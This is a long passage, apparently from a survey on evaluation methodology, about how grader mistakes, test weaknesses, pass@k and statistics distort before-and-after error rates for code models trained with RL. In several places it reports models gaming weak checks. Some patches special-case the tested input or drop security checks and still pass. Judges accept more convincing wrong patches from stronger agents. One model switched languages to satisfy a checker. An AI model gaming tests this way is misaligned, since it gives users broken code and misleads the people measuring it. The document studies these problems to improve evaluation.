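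To separate the two effects, Rajan drew random sets of tasks that the attacker had also passed. In 9% of these sets, the gap was at least as large as the observed one, so a single run is weak evidence. With three runs combined, the figure fell to 1.4%. Weak tests therefore seem to raise scores, but the additional effect is modest and the data are correlational.

The same check works on patches from training data. SWE-smith is a set of software tasks whose makers also released 5,016 records of an agent solving them, called trajectories. They kept only trajectories whose patches passed the tests, and used them to train another model. Rajan compared 873 of these patches with the gold fixes:

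- 530 (60.7%) behaved differently on at least one input.
- 169 (19.4%) behaved differently on an input that the issue describes.
- 60 (6.9%) were wrong fixes, according to a language model that reviewed the 169.

The other 109 were harmless or unclear. A second model confirmed 56 of the 60 and called 32 more wrong, so the share of wrong patches is 6.4% if both reviewers must agree and 10.5% if one is enough. No person checked these labels, and the 12 projects were not a random sample. Some of the wrong patches treated the tested input as a special case, some dropped a security check and some fixed only part of the problem. A model that trains on these patches is rewarded for mistakes, and a later section covers the effects.

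The repaired SWE-Bench Pro also accepts some wrong patches. Rajan's attacker found wrong patches that passed the tests for 23 of 100 sampled tasks, and the checks were inconclusive for another 35. Engineers had spent 404 hours on the repair, but mostly to fix tests that reject correct work.

### Six fixes for one issue

Studies of these benchmarks define a wrong fix in several ways. Suppose a model writes six patches for the same issue, and each grader applies its own definition perfectly. The patches are invented, but each has a counterpart in the studies above or below.

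| Patch | Benchmark tests | All tests in the project | Same behaviour as gold patch | Does what the issue requires | Maintainer accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and tidy | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Correct, but the tests expect another function name | fail | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Solves only the case in the tests | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Breaks a feature with tests elsewhere | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |
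| Correct, but differs from the gold patch where the issue is silent | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Correct, but repeats forty lines of existing code | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Error rate | 17% | 33% | 50% | 33% | 50% |

Two graders can give the same rate while failing different patches. For example, the second and fourth graders both give 33%, but only one rejects the patch with the unexpected function name.

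Most of the studies below regrade only patches that passed the benchmark's tests. They leave out patches that failed, such as the second one in the table, so their corrections can only raise the error rate. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified had the opposite bias because it covered tasks that a model often failed.

### Comparing behaviour and adding tests

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran all the projects' tests on 877 passing patches from three agents. Of these, 68 (7.8%) failed. These are clear errors, because the patches broke something that the benchmark didn't check.

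They then used PatchDiff to look for less obvious differences. A language model is given the gold patch and the agent's patch and writes tests that pass with one and fail with the other. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times per patch to remove unstable ones. It found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). On its own, this method, called differential testing, counts any departure from the gold patch.

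The researchers examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand to decide whether their departures were errors. They found 22 wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51. If the sample is typical and only those 22 were wrong, about 11% of all passing patches are wrong, including those that only the project's tests caught. If the 51 undecided patches were also wrong, the share would be about 31%. A later review, *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), reports only the raw counts and warns that any such extrapolation depends on how the sample was drawn.

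Yu and colleagues built UTBoost, a tool that uses a language model to add tests to the benchmark. Two of the researchers check any test on which the gold patch and a model's patch disagree. The added tests exposed the faulty seaborn patch described above and showed that 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified had insufficient tests. On these tasks, 92 of 584 passing patches were wrong (15.7%). That share is high because it covers only tasks with known gaps in their tests, so it can't be compared with the 7.8% above.

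Both methods use the gold patch to define correct behavior. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the task description instead. An AI agent lists what the description requires, looks for requirements that a particular patch may violate, and writes tests for them. A test is kept only if the gold patch passes it and a second agent, using the description alone, judges it fair. A model therefore doesn't fail just because its patch differs from the gold patch.

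By this standard, 7.6% of 805 passing patches on SWE-bench Verified were wrong, as were 29.2% of 751 on the original SWE-Bench Pro. Counting these patches as errors raises the strict error rate from 19.5% to 25.6% on Verified and from 48.6% to 63.6% on Pro. Across five benchmarks, 34.4% of passing patches were wrong, but this figure mostly reflects DeepSWE, a set of tasks that engineers wrote from scratch. DeepSWE accounted for 1,240 of the 1,545 wrong patches.

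The study's results call for some caution because many of its new tests may have been unfair. To save money, Yao and colleagues also tried reusing each new test on all other patches for the same task, on three of the benchmarks. The reused tests failed 1,863 patches, but the full audit of each patch had failed only about half of those. A fair test fails only wrong patches, so either the full audit missed more than 900 wrong patches or many of the tests were unfair. The researchers mainly blame vague task descriptions, which points to unfair tests.

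Rajan's results for DeepSWE support the same conclusion. Of 1,344 passing patches from five leading models, 542 (40%) produced a different result from the gold patch on something the instructions require. Two language models both classified 47 of these as wrong. A stricter review confirmed 12, or 0.9% of the 1,344, which is best read as a minimum. TestJack's figure for DeepSWE was 43.5%. The two studies used different models and patches, but their different rules for confirming an error probably account for much of the gap.

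Tests that language models write also need checking. When Rajan had a model write tests to block known wrong patches, 61.9% of the tests that ran properly failed on the gold patch. Adding them unchecked would have caused correct fixes to be counted as errors.

### Language models as judges

A language model can also read a patch and classify it as correct or incorrect. This costs little money and needs no tests, and the model can take account of things that tests miss. What it counts as an error depends on its instructions and on how it interprets the issue.

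Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested three Claude 5.5 models as judges of 90 patches for Django, a Python framework for websites. All 90 had passed the benchmark's tests. Based mainly on SWE-ABS, a stronger set of tests, the researchers labelled 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. The judges could read the project's code and run their own tests, but they still accepted 45% of the wrong patches at the best setting and 78% at the worst. More effort helped all three models. When reviewing correct patches, the judges rejected the patch in only 27 of 315 reviews across all settings, or about 9%.

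For 32 of the 55 patches labelled wrong, the failing test may require more than the issue describes, so a judge that accepts such a patch may be right. Overly strict tests may also explain some of the difference between SWE-ABS and TestJack. SWE-ABS rejects 18.6% of the passing patches from 39 agents on SWE-bench Verified, more than twice TestJack's share.

*Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) also found that an LLM judge leaned towards accepting patches. Using a written list of criteria, the judge accepted 93% of the patches that human raters considered valid, but only 65% of the patches it accepted were valid. The human raters had at first disagreed about 14 of the judge's 22 false accepts.

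A constant bias would be less of a problem for a comparison before and after RL than one that changes with the model. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) applied three fixed judges to 35 SWE-bench Verified submissions that used the same agent software, mostly with different models. The judges accepted failed patches more often when the patches came from more capable agents.

Suppose 40% of a model's patches are correct both before and after training, and a judge accepts 90% of the correct ones each time. If the judge accepts 20% of the wrong patches before training and 35% afterwards, because the wrong patches look more convincing, the model's pass rate rises from 48% to 57%. The apparent error rate falls by nine points although the model has not improved. Correcting for the judge's known mistakes doesn't necessarily help. When Li used mistake rates measured on an older version to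 correct the score of a newer one, the average error in the comparison grew from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

Li counted a patch as failed if the benchmark's tests rejected it, but those tests sometimes reject correct patches. Stronger agents may produce more of these wrongly rejected patches, and the judges would be right to accept them. Human review could show whether the tests or the judges were wrong, but Li had not yet done it.

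### Review by maintainers

A project's maintainers decide whether to accept a fix. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by AI models as they would any other contribution (METR, 2026). The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and accepted only 68% of them, although the projects had merged them all. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than under the benchmark's tests (35 points lower without it), and roughly half of the passing patches would not have been merged.

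Maintainers rejected some patches because they failed to solve the issue or broke other code, and rejected others that worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Patches of the second kind wouldn't count as errors under the other graders. The test was also harder than real work because the models had one attempt, while a human contributor can usually revise a patch after comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better.

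METR also checked for false rejects and found a valid patch among the failed ones for only 1 of 27 issues. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit. With a sample of 27, the true share could be as high as about 19%. OpenAI also counted tasks with unfair tests, not correct patches that had failed, and a model can fail an unfair task with a patch that is wrong anyway. Finally, the models in METR's study were mostly weaker than the ones that now fail only the hardest tasks.

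Whether patches are graded by tests or by maintainers can affect the measured improvement between models as well as the error rate. METR found that from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, many patches moved from failing the tests to passing them but being rejected by maintainers for poor code quality. The error rate under the tests fell substantially, while the share of patches that maintainers would merge barely rose.

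## Turning verdicts into a before-and-after figure

After a grader gives its verdicts, the evaluator still has to decide which failures to count, what to divide them by and how to compare the two models. Depending on these choices, the same verdicts can show errors falling by half, falling by a fifth or rising.

### Four results from one set of programs

In *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train K2-Think-SFT, an open model, to write Verilog. (RTL stands for register-transfer level, a way of describing circuits.) The reward was 1.0 for a circuit that worked in simulation, plus 0.1 for an answer in the right format. Before and after training, the model wrote ten programs for each of the 156 problems in VerilogEval, or 1,560 programs each time.

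A Verilog program first has to parse and then compile. After that, a testbench simulates the circuit and checks its outputs.

| Outcome | Before RL | After RL | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not parse | 15.4% | 7.4% | −52% |
| Parses but does not compile | 6.9% | 4.2% | −39% |
| Compiles but fails the testbench | 13.1% | 16.6% | +27% |
| Passes | 64.5% | 71.8% | +11% |

A paper could draw any of these conclusions from the table:

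- Parse and compile failures fell from 22.3% to 11.6%, a 48% reduction.
- All errors fell from 35.5% to 28.2%, a 21% reduction.
- Testbench failures rose from 13.1% to 16.6%, a 27% increase.
- Among programs that compiled, the share that were wrong rose from 16.9% to 18.8%, an 11% increase.

All four figures are correct, but only the 21% describes the strict error rate. A reader who saw "48% fewer errors" would probably assume the model now produced about half as many broken circuits.

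### Why testbench failures rose

After training, about 167 more programs compiled, about 114 more passed the testbench, and about 55 more failed it. The last two figures don't add up exactly to the first because the published rates are rounded.

Fixing one fault can expose another, as in the `best_product` example. If a program has a missing bracket and also counts to the wrong number, the counting mistake stays hidden until the model learns to close its brackets. Liu and colleagues hypothesize the same explanation.

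Training changes which programs compile, so the before and after error percentages among compiling programs describe different sets. The newly compiling programs probably come more often from hard problems, where the model is more likely to get the logic wrong. The share of compiling programs that are wrong can therefore rise even if the model hasn't become worse at any single problem.

A finer breakdown in the same paper counts a testbench failure as "unsolvable" if none of the model's ten programs for that problem passes. These failures rose from 9.1% to 10.2% of all programs after training. The rise does not indicate a loss of knowledge, since the number of problems without a passing program fell from 34 to 25. It happened because the label covers only programs that compile, and more of the programs for unsolved problems compiled after training (about 159 of 250, compared with about 142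 of 340 before).

Ten failures are also weak evidence that a problem is "unsolvable", because a model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all ten attempts in about 60% of cases.

### Did training merely teach the model to compile?

Liu and colleagues conclude that this kind of training only teaches models to compile. They also write that the number of wrong programs stays similar and that the programs just get further before failing, but in their own results that number fell from about 554 to about 440.

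The claim about compiling has more support. The pass rate is the share of programs that compile multiplied by the share of those that pass:

before RL: 77.6% × 83.1% = 64.5%

after RL: 88.4% × 81.2% = 71.8%

The whole net gain comes from the first factor. But a program that compiles can still fail, and the number of passing programs rose by about two thirds as much as the number of compiling ones. Either the model could already design these circuits and syntax errors had hidden this, or it also learned some design during training.

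An evaluator could separate these explanations by fixing only the syntax errors in the old programs that didn't compile, then running the testbench on them. If roughly two thirds passed, syntax would account for most of the gain. The paper doesn't include this experiment. Whichever explanation is right, "merely" seems too dismissive for a change that produced 114 more working circuits.

### Problems gained and lost

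A model's error rate can fall even when it gets worse on some problems. To look for such problems, Liu and colleagues labeled each problem with the most common outcome of its ten programs and compared the labels before and after RL. For K2-Think-SFT, the label improved on 46 problems, worsened on 34 and stayed the same on 76. The most common improvement, seen on 21 problems, was from syntax errors to passing. Of the 34 problems that worsened, 30 had been labeled as passing before RL, and on 13 of those, none of the ten new programs passed.

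The researchers also trained K2-Think, a version of the model that had already been through general RL. Its pass rate rose by a similar amount, from 67.1% to 73.1%, but it still mostly passed all 107 problems that it had mostly passed before training, and its results got worse on only two problems. The researchers suggest that the earlier RL stabilised the model's abilities.

Another possible explanation is that the before-and-after figures for K2-Think-SFT compare results from different problems. If each problem's result before RL were matched with the result of a random problem after RL, the published outcome rates imply that about 76 problems would keep the same label and about 28 would lose their pass. The reported numbers are 76 and 30. Difficulty usually carries over between versions of a model, and it did for K2-Think, where 135 problems kept their label compared with about 80 under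 random matching. The paper also reports that problems with a high pass rate before RL changed little on average, which is hard to reconcile with losing 30 of about 100 passes.

This doesn't prove that the researchers matched the wrong problems, but they could check quickly by comparing the problem names in the two result files. A mismatch would affect the list of lost passes but not the 21% reduction.

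### The same shift in Python

Wang and colleagues, who developed DHRCL, published a similar breakdown for Qwen3-8B. DHRCL rewards the model separately for valid syntax, running without a crash, passing tests and resembling a reference solution in structure. The table also includes a version trained with plain GRPO, which earned a reward only for passing every test. The figures are averages over six benchmarks and, for the trained models, three training runs.

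| Outcome | Before RL | Plain GRPO | DHRCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | 8.0% | 7.3% | 4.8% |
| Runtime error | 9.7% | 8.7% | 5.9% |
| Timeout | 4.8% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| Wrong answer | 32.7% | 32.0% | 36.1% |
| Accepted | 44.8% | 47.9% | 50.3% |

With DHRCL, execution failures fell from 22.5% to 13.6%, a relative drop of 40%. But wrong answers rose by 10%, so total errors fell by only 10%. Among programs that ran to the end, the share with wrong answers barely changed, from 42.2% to 41.8%, so the model improved mostly by producing more programs that run.

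Plain GRPO reduced execution failures by only 2.4 points, but accepted programs rose by 3.1 points and wrong answers fell slightly, so RL does not always increase wrong answers. DHRCL's separate rewards for syntax and execution probably explain much of the difference between the two methods. DHRCL still had the lower strict error rate, so its extra wrong answers are not a reason to prefer plain GRPO.

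CodeRL showed a version of this shift in 2022. On both the example tests and the hidden tests for APPS, Le and colleagues found fewer compile errors, fewer failed tests and more passes with RL. Runtime errors increased, which they attributed to programs that now compiled but then crashed. They warn that some wrong programs pass the example tests, so the hidden tests are better evidence of improvement.

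### Percentage points and percentages

A change from 35.5% to 28.2% is a fall of 7.3 percentage points or a relative fall of 21%. Neither is wrong, but they can rank results differently. DHRCL's results on two of its benchmarks show this:

| Benchmark | Errors before RL | Errors after RL | Change in points | Relative change in errors | Relative change in passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.0% | 6.9% | −2.1 | −23% | +2% |
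| CodeElo | 83.8% | 68.6% | −15.2 | −18% | +94% |

Measured in points, the improvement on CodeElo is seven times as large as the one on HumanEval, but the relative reduction in errors is larger on HumanEval. CodeElo alone accounts for 46% of the average gain across the six benchmarks, so the average gain would be much smaller without it.

A paper can make a small change sound large by reporting it relative to the pass rate or the error rate, whichever is smaller. *DRIVE* (2025) reports a 37.8% relative improvement on Codeforces problems, where its model had a pass rate of 18.2% and a rival had 13.2%. Their error rates were 81.8% and 86.8%, so the DRIVE model made about 6% fewer errors. This compares two different models, not one model before and after RL, but the arithmetic is the same. When a model passes nearly every task, the error rate is the smaller base. Claude Opus 5 failed only 4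 of the 642 tasks in the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, so fixing two of them would halve its errors.

The size of the change also depends on which model counts as "before". Le and colleagues started from a model with a pass@1 of 2.00% on APPS. Training that combined RL with more supervised learning raised this to 2.20%, which is 10% more passes and 0.2% fewer errors. More supervised learning without RL lowered pass@1 to 1.50%, so the RL model had 47% more passes than the model trained this way. The first comparison measures the combined effect of RL and the extra supervised learning, so only the second shows what RL added.

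The simplest remedy is to print both error rates and name the starting model. Readers can then work out any of these percentages themselves.

### One attempt or several

The strict error rate is relevant to a user who takes the first program the model writes. If the user can generate several programs and reliably find a correct one, pass@k is more relevant.

The obvious way to measure pass@k is to generate *k* programs per problem and check whether any pass, but the result varies a lot from one attempt to the next. Chen and colleagues instead generate a larger number *n*, count the *c* that pass, and calculate the chance that a random selection of *k* contains at least one of them:

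pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* programs from *n*. The fraction is the probability that all *k* chosen programs failed. The evaluator calculates this for each problem and averages the results.

Suppose 2 of 10 programs pass and *k* is 5. There are 252 ways to choose five programs, and 56 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 77.8%. Treating the observed pass rate of 20% as exact instead gives 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67.2%. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. Its estimates are too low on average, especially when *n* is small, so an evaluator who generated 10 programs per problem before RL and 100 afterwards could measure an improvement with the shortcut even if the model had not improved.

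K2-Think-SFT improved on both measures. Its pass@10 rose from 78.2% to 84.0%, so the share of problems it failed in all ten attempts fell by 27%. But pass@1 and pass@k can also move in opposite directions. A model with a 30% chance of solving any problem on each attempt has a pass@1 of 30% and a pass@10 of 97%. If RL made it always solve half the problems and never solve the rest, both figures would be 50%. The strict error rate would fall from 70% to 50%, while the share of problems unsolved after ten attempts would rise from 3% to 50%.

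Researchers disagree about whether something like this happens in practice. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that on three code benchmarks, as in mathematics, RL models lead on the first attempt but the original models overtake them when both get many attempts. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) found no such reversal on LiveCodeBench, where its 7-billion-parameter RL model stayed about 10% ahead up to 1,024 attempts. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) also found RL models ahead on that benchmark, including DeepCoder, which the first study had tested too. But the 2026 study used only 20 samples per problem, probably too few to show a reversal.

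Some of the disagreement may come from noise and test settings. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, retested nine public RL models on mathematics problems at common length limits. The original model often appeared to overtake the RL model, but only one of these reversals was statistically supported, and only narrowly. With a longer limit and new problems, two small models showed a clear reversal and two larger ones did not.

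Yang also tested two of the RL models on 542 coding problems from HumanEval+ and MBPP+. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens per answer, both had a higher pass@1 than the original model. With about 2,000 tokens, both were significantly worse for every *k* up to 64. The shorter limit cut off half of the original model's answers but 61% to 82% of the RL models' answers. Changing only the length limit therefore changed the measured effect of RL on these problems from fewer errors to more.

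The sampling temperature, which controls how varied a model's answers are, also affects pass@k. For one Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. The K2-Think results all use 0.2, so their pass@10 may be lower than these models could achieve at a higher temperature.

Some scores labelled pass@1 also involve far more than one attempt. On the introductory problems in APPS, Codex passed 4.1% of the time. When Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 programs per problem and kept only those that passed the examples in the description, pass@1 rose to 22.8%. The error rate fell from 95.9% to 77.2% without any training. To measure the effect of RL, an evaluator has to generate and select programs the same way before and after training.

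### All tests passed or a share of tests passed

Some papers report the average share of tests passed instead of the share of programs that pass them all. Suppose two models each write one program for each of ten problems, and each problem has ten tests. Model A passes nine tests on every problem. Model B passes all ten tests on six problems and none on the other four.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
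| Tests passed | 90% | 60% |
| Problems fully solved | 0% | 60% |
| Strict error rate | 100% | 40% |

If RL turned model A into model B, the strict error rate would fall from 100% to 40%, while the share of failed tests would rise from 10% to 40%. A user who needs working programs would much prefer model B, because model A hasn't produced any yet. Model A may still be closer to solving every problem, for instance if the same small mistake causes all its failures.

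The share of tests passed also depends on how many easy tests the suite contains. On a yes-or-no problem, a program that always prints "No" passes half the tests if the answers are evenly split. Adding tests with the answer "No" would raise its score.

When a model solves almost nothing, the measure can still show progress that the strict rate misses, but authors should label it as partial credit. According to Chen and colleagues, the APPS paper reported it to give a less noisy figure because the strict scores were so low. A later section covers using the share of tests passed as a training reward.

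### How much of the change could be chance

Chance affects a before-and-after comparison in three ways. The model may write a better or worse program on a given attempt, and the benchmark may happen to contain problems that suit one version. Training may also turn out differently with another *seed*, the number that sets the random choices in a run.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated how large a difference in pass rate has to be on HumanEval's 164 problems to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. For two models with pass rates near 50% and one program per problem, the threshold is 11 points if the evaluator treats the two scores as unrelated. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers it to 8 points, and averaging over many programs per problem as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

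Comparing problem by problem helps because hard problems tend to be hard for both models. Suppose 50 of 100 programs pass before RL and 58 afterwards, with one program per problem. The gain is 8 points, but how certain it is depends on how many problems changed in each direction:

| | Newly pass | No longer pass | Gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few changes | 8 | 0 | 8 points | 3 to 13 points |
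| Many changes | 28 | 20 | 8 points | −5 to 21 points |

The interval is the gain plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If *g* problems newly pass and *l* no longer pass, out of *n* in total, then:

standard error = √(g + l − (g − l)²/n) / n

An evaluator who ignored the pairing would get an interval of about −6 to 22 points in both cases, which would make the clear improvement in the first row look as uncertain as the doubtful one in the second.

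The same formula gives a rough check on the Verilog results if each problem's most common outcome counts as its single verdict. K2-Think-SFT lost 30 passes and must have gained about 41 to match the rise in its pass rate, so the interval for its gain runs from about −3 to 18 points. K2-Think lost none and gained about 9, which gives an interval of 2 to 9 points, so its gain is smaller but better supported. If the researchers did match the wrong problems for K2-Think-SFT, a correct comparison would probably narrow that model's interval.

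Extra computing power usually makes a comparison more reliable when it is used to test more problems rather than to generate more programs per problem. More programs per problem reduce only the random variation between attempts, while more problems also reduce the variation that comes from which problems are in the benchmark. In one of Yang's mathematics comparisons, 128 answers to each of 4,000 problems gave an 88% chance of detecting a real difference, while the same total number of answers spread over 1,000 problems gave a 49% chance.

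DHRCL, for example, reports its gain carefully. Its average pass@1 was 50.3%, compared with 49.2% for its closest rival, VeRPO, which the researchers trained on the same data with the same budget. The gain is 1.1 points, with a 95% interval of 0.6 to 1.5. DHRCL's error rate is therefore 49.7%, compared with 50.8% for VeRPO, a relative reduction of about 2%.

Wang and colleagues calculated the interval with a paired bootstrap. They drew problems at random from the original set, with some appearing more than once and others not at all. They kept both models' results for each problem together and recalculated the gain. They repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the gains as the interval. The interval lies entirely above zero, so the gain is unlikely to come from a lucky choice of problems alone. However, the interval may be slightly too narrow because HumanEval and HumanEval+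 share their problems.

An interval of this kind usually leaves out variation between training runs, as *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) points out for its own results. Resampling problems can show how the trained models would do on other problems, but not how much the models would differ if they were trained again. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) includes this variation by drawing training runs at random, then drawing test items within each run. It has only three runs per method, so its intervals are approximate.

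Wang and colleagues also used three seeds per method, and the average scores had a standard deviation of 0.2 points across seeds. This variation alone gives a rough interval of 0.6 to 1.6 points for the gain. If the published interval covers only the choice of problems, combining the two sources gives about 0.5 to 1.7 points, which still excludes zero. Random variation between training runs can be larger than this. In Chambon and colleagues' experiments, it could account for about 1.6 points.

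The interval also applies only to the comparison with VeRPO. The paper gives no interval for the 5.5-point gain over the model before training. Liu and colleagues report a single training run for each Verilog model, so their results can't show how much a second run would have differed.

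## How grader mistakes distort a reduction and how to correct for them

A confidence interval shows how much of a measured change could be due to chance, but it doesn't account for the grader's mistakes. A test suite that accepts a wrong program will accept it again no matter how often the evaluator resamples the problems. To estimate the share of programs that are correct from the share that pass, an evaluator has to know how often the grader accepts wrong programs and how often it rejects correct ones.

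Let *p* be the true pass rate, meaning the share of a model's programs that are correct. Let *s* be the share of correct programs that the grader accepts (its recall), and *f* the share of wrong programs that it accepts (its false-accept rate). Every passing program is either a correct one or a false accept, so the measured pass rate *q* has two parts:

q = s p + f (1 − p)

This is the same as q = f + (s − f) p. If *s* and *f* stay the same during training, the first *f* cancels when the evaluator subtracts one measured pass rate from the other:

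measured change = (s − f) × true change

A grader whose mistake rates stay the same before and after training shrinks the measured gain in percentage points. Suppose it accepts 95% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones, and training raises the true pass rate from 40% to 50%. The measured pass rate then rises from 44% to 52.5%, a gain of 8.5 points instead of 10.

| | Before RL | After RL | Change |
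|---|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 40% | 50% | +10 points |
| Measured pass rate | 44% | 52.5% | +8.5 points |
| True error rate | 60% | 50% | −16.7% |
| Measured error rate | 56% | 47.5% | −15.2% |

False accepts alone would not have changed the relative fall in errors, because they hide the same fraction of wrong programs before and after training. With *s* at 1, the measured error rate would go from 54% to 45%, which is still a fall of 16.7%. The measured fall differs from the true one because false rejects add failures that no improvement in the model can remove. False rejects matter most for strong models. If the true error rate halves from 4% to 2%, the rate measured with the same grader falls from 8.4% to 6.7%, a drop of only 20%.

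The measured pass rate itself can be too high or too low. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show that the two kinds of mistake cancel when the true pass rate is f / (f + 1 − s), which is two thirds with the rates above. The measured rate is too high for models below that point and too low for models above it.

### When the mistake rates change during training

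Measured errors can fall without any real improvement, as in the earlier example of a judge that accepted more wrong patches after training. If *p* stays at 40% and *f* rises from 0.10 to 0.20, measured errors fall from 56% to 50%, a reduction of 10.7%. Similarly, if *p* stays at 40% and *f* at 0.10, a rise in *s* from 0.80 to 0.95 lowers measured errors from 62% to 56%.

The false-accept rate *f* is an average over the model's wrong programs, so it can change even if the tests don't. A program that doesn't compile never passes. Suppose the tests accept 20% of the wrong programs that do run. If half of the wrong programs don't compile before training, *f* is 10%. If only a fifth don't compile after training, *f* rises to 16%, because a larger share of the wrong programs reaches the tests. The shift from compile errors to wrong answers described in the previous section could have this effect.

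*f* also depends on which problems the model gets wrong. Suppose the tests accept 5% of wrong programs on easy problems and 20% on hard ones, and the model's mistakes are evenly split between the two. If training removes half of the mistakes on easy problems and none on hard ones, *f* rises from 12.5% to 15%.

A better model may also make mistakes that are harder to detect. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models judge one another's answers to mathematics, knowledge and reasoning questions without a reference answer. The judges caught far fewer of the stronger models' mistakes. According to *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), the share of wrong answers the judges caught fell from 68% to 17%, so *f* rose from 0.32 to 0.83. Gupta and Joshi hypothesize that the same effect occurs in graders that use a reference,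 such as tests. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found that the share of rewarded programs failing a second suite stayed roughly level over 400 training steps, which is some evidence against a steady rise.

The share of correct programs that pass rises if the model learns an output format that the checker happens to accept. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a model learned to answer in Chinese because the checker rejected correct answers in English. The share can fall if the model starts to solve harder problems, where a correct program is more likely to exceed a time limit or fail an invalid test.

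*Knowledge Boundary Probing and Demand-Guided Intervention for LLM-Based Power System Code Generation* (Wu, Wang and Fan, 2026) provides an example from code, although it involved no training. It compares two ways of helping models write power-grid simulations, using a grader that checked one final number against a reference. Among the model-task combinations that passed under both methods, engineers confirmed that the program had carried out the requested analysis in 88% of cases under one method and 66% under the other. Harder tasks can't explain the gap, because the models and tasks were the same. These figures are precision rather than *f*, but they show that the same check can be much more trustworthy for one set of outputs than for another.

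### Correcting the pass rate

Solving the formula for *p* gives the correction:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how many people have a disease when the test is imperfect. For the example above, it gives (0.44 − 0.10) / 0.85 = 40% before training and (0.525 − 0.10) / 0.85 = 50% afterwards.

The second result depends on *f* still being 0.10 after training. If *f* was 0.14 by then, the true pass rate was (0.525 − 0.14) / 0.81, or 47.5%, and errors fell from 60% to 52.5%. That is a reduction of 12.5% instead of 16.7%, or a quarter smaller.

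The correction can also be very imprecise. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) apply the correction to HIV tests on 225 pregnant women in East Africa, of whom 5.3% tested positive. The corrected figure is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About 80% of the variance comes from uncertainty in the test's false-positive rate, which researchers had measured on only 32 people without HIV.

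With very few labels, the correction can produce an impossible result. If the estimate of *f* is higher than the measured pass rate, the corrected pass rate is negative. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one of the two mistake rates was estimated from three labels, and three of four corrected figures were negative. Such a result usually means that the mistake rates are wrong or were measured on a different kind of output.

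Estimating *s* and *f* once and using them for both models can make a comparison less accurate than leaving the scores uncorrected. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which the model Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on a set of biology questions, but 12.7 points less accurate according to the raw verdicts of a language model judge. Correcting both scores with one shared pair of mistake rates changed the estimated difference from −12.7 to −33 points, with a confidence interval entirely below zero. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (s − f was 0.09) but did better on Qwen's (0.38).

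Using separate rates for the two models moved the estimated difference to almost zero, with an interval from −64 to +53 points. That interval is too wide to be useful, but it doesn't support a confident conclusion in the wrong direction. The correction divides by s − f, so a small s − f magnifies every error. Fiedler got better results with PPI++, a method that starts from the share of correct answers in a hand-checked sample and gives the judge's verdicts less weight the worse the judge is. It got the direction right but put the difference at about 14 points. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also compares the Rogan–Gladen correction with more efficient methods of this kind.

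The models before and after RL count as two different models here, so an evaluator has to estimate *s* and *f* separately for each, using programs that model wrote. Gupta and Joshi likewise recommend reporting both rates at the start and end of training.

### Rescoring the saved programs

The estimates can come from programs that the evaluator already has:

1. Save every answer from both models in its original form, along with the problem and the generation settings. Generating new answers later would add random variation.
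2. Run all the saved answers through the same two or more graders, on the same machine. One should be the grader behind the reported figure, and another should be stricter or built in a different way.
3. For each model, count the programs with each combination of verdicts.
4. Draw a random sample from every combination, including those where the graders agree, and have people decide which programs are correct. Mix the two models' programs, and hide the verdicts and the model's name.
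5. Multiply the share of correct programs in each sample by the number of programs it represents, and add up the results.
6. Report the change under each grader, the change according to the audit, and an interval.

Counting the combinations in step 3 can reveal changes that don't show in the total. In *CodeAssay*, Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026) regraded 1,890 saved programs after repairing their benchmark's tests and task descriptions. Of these, 83 went from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass, so the overall pass rate rose only from 91.0% to 91.2%. But the gap between the best and worst of seven models grew from 11.9 to 23.7 percentage points.

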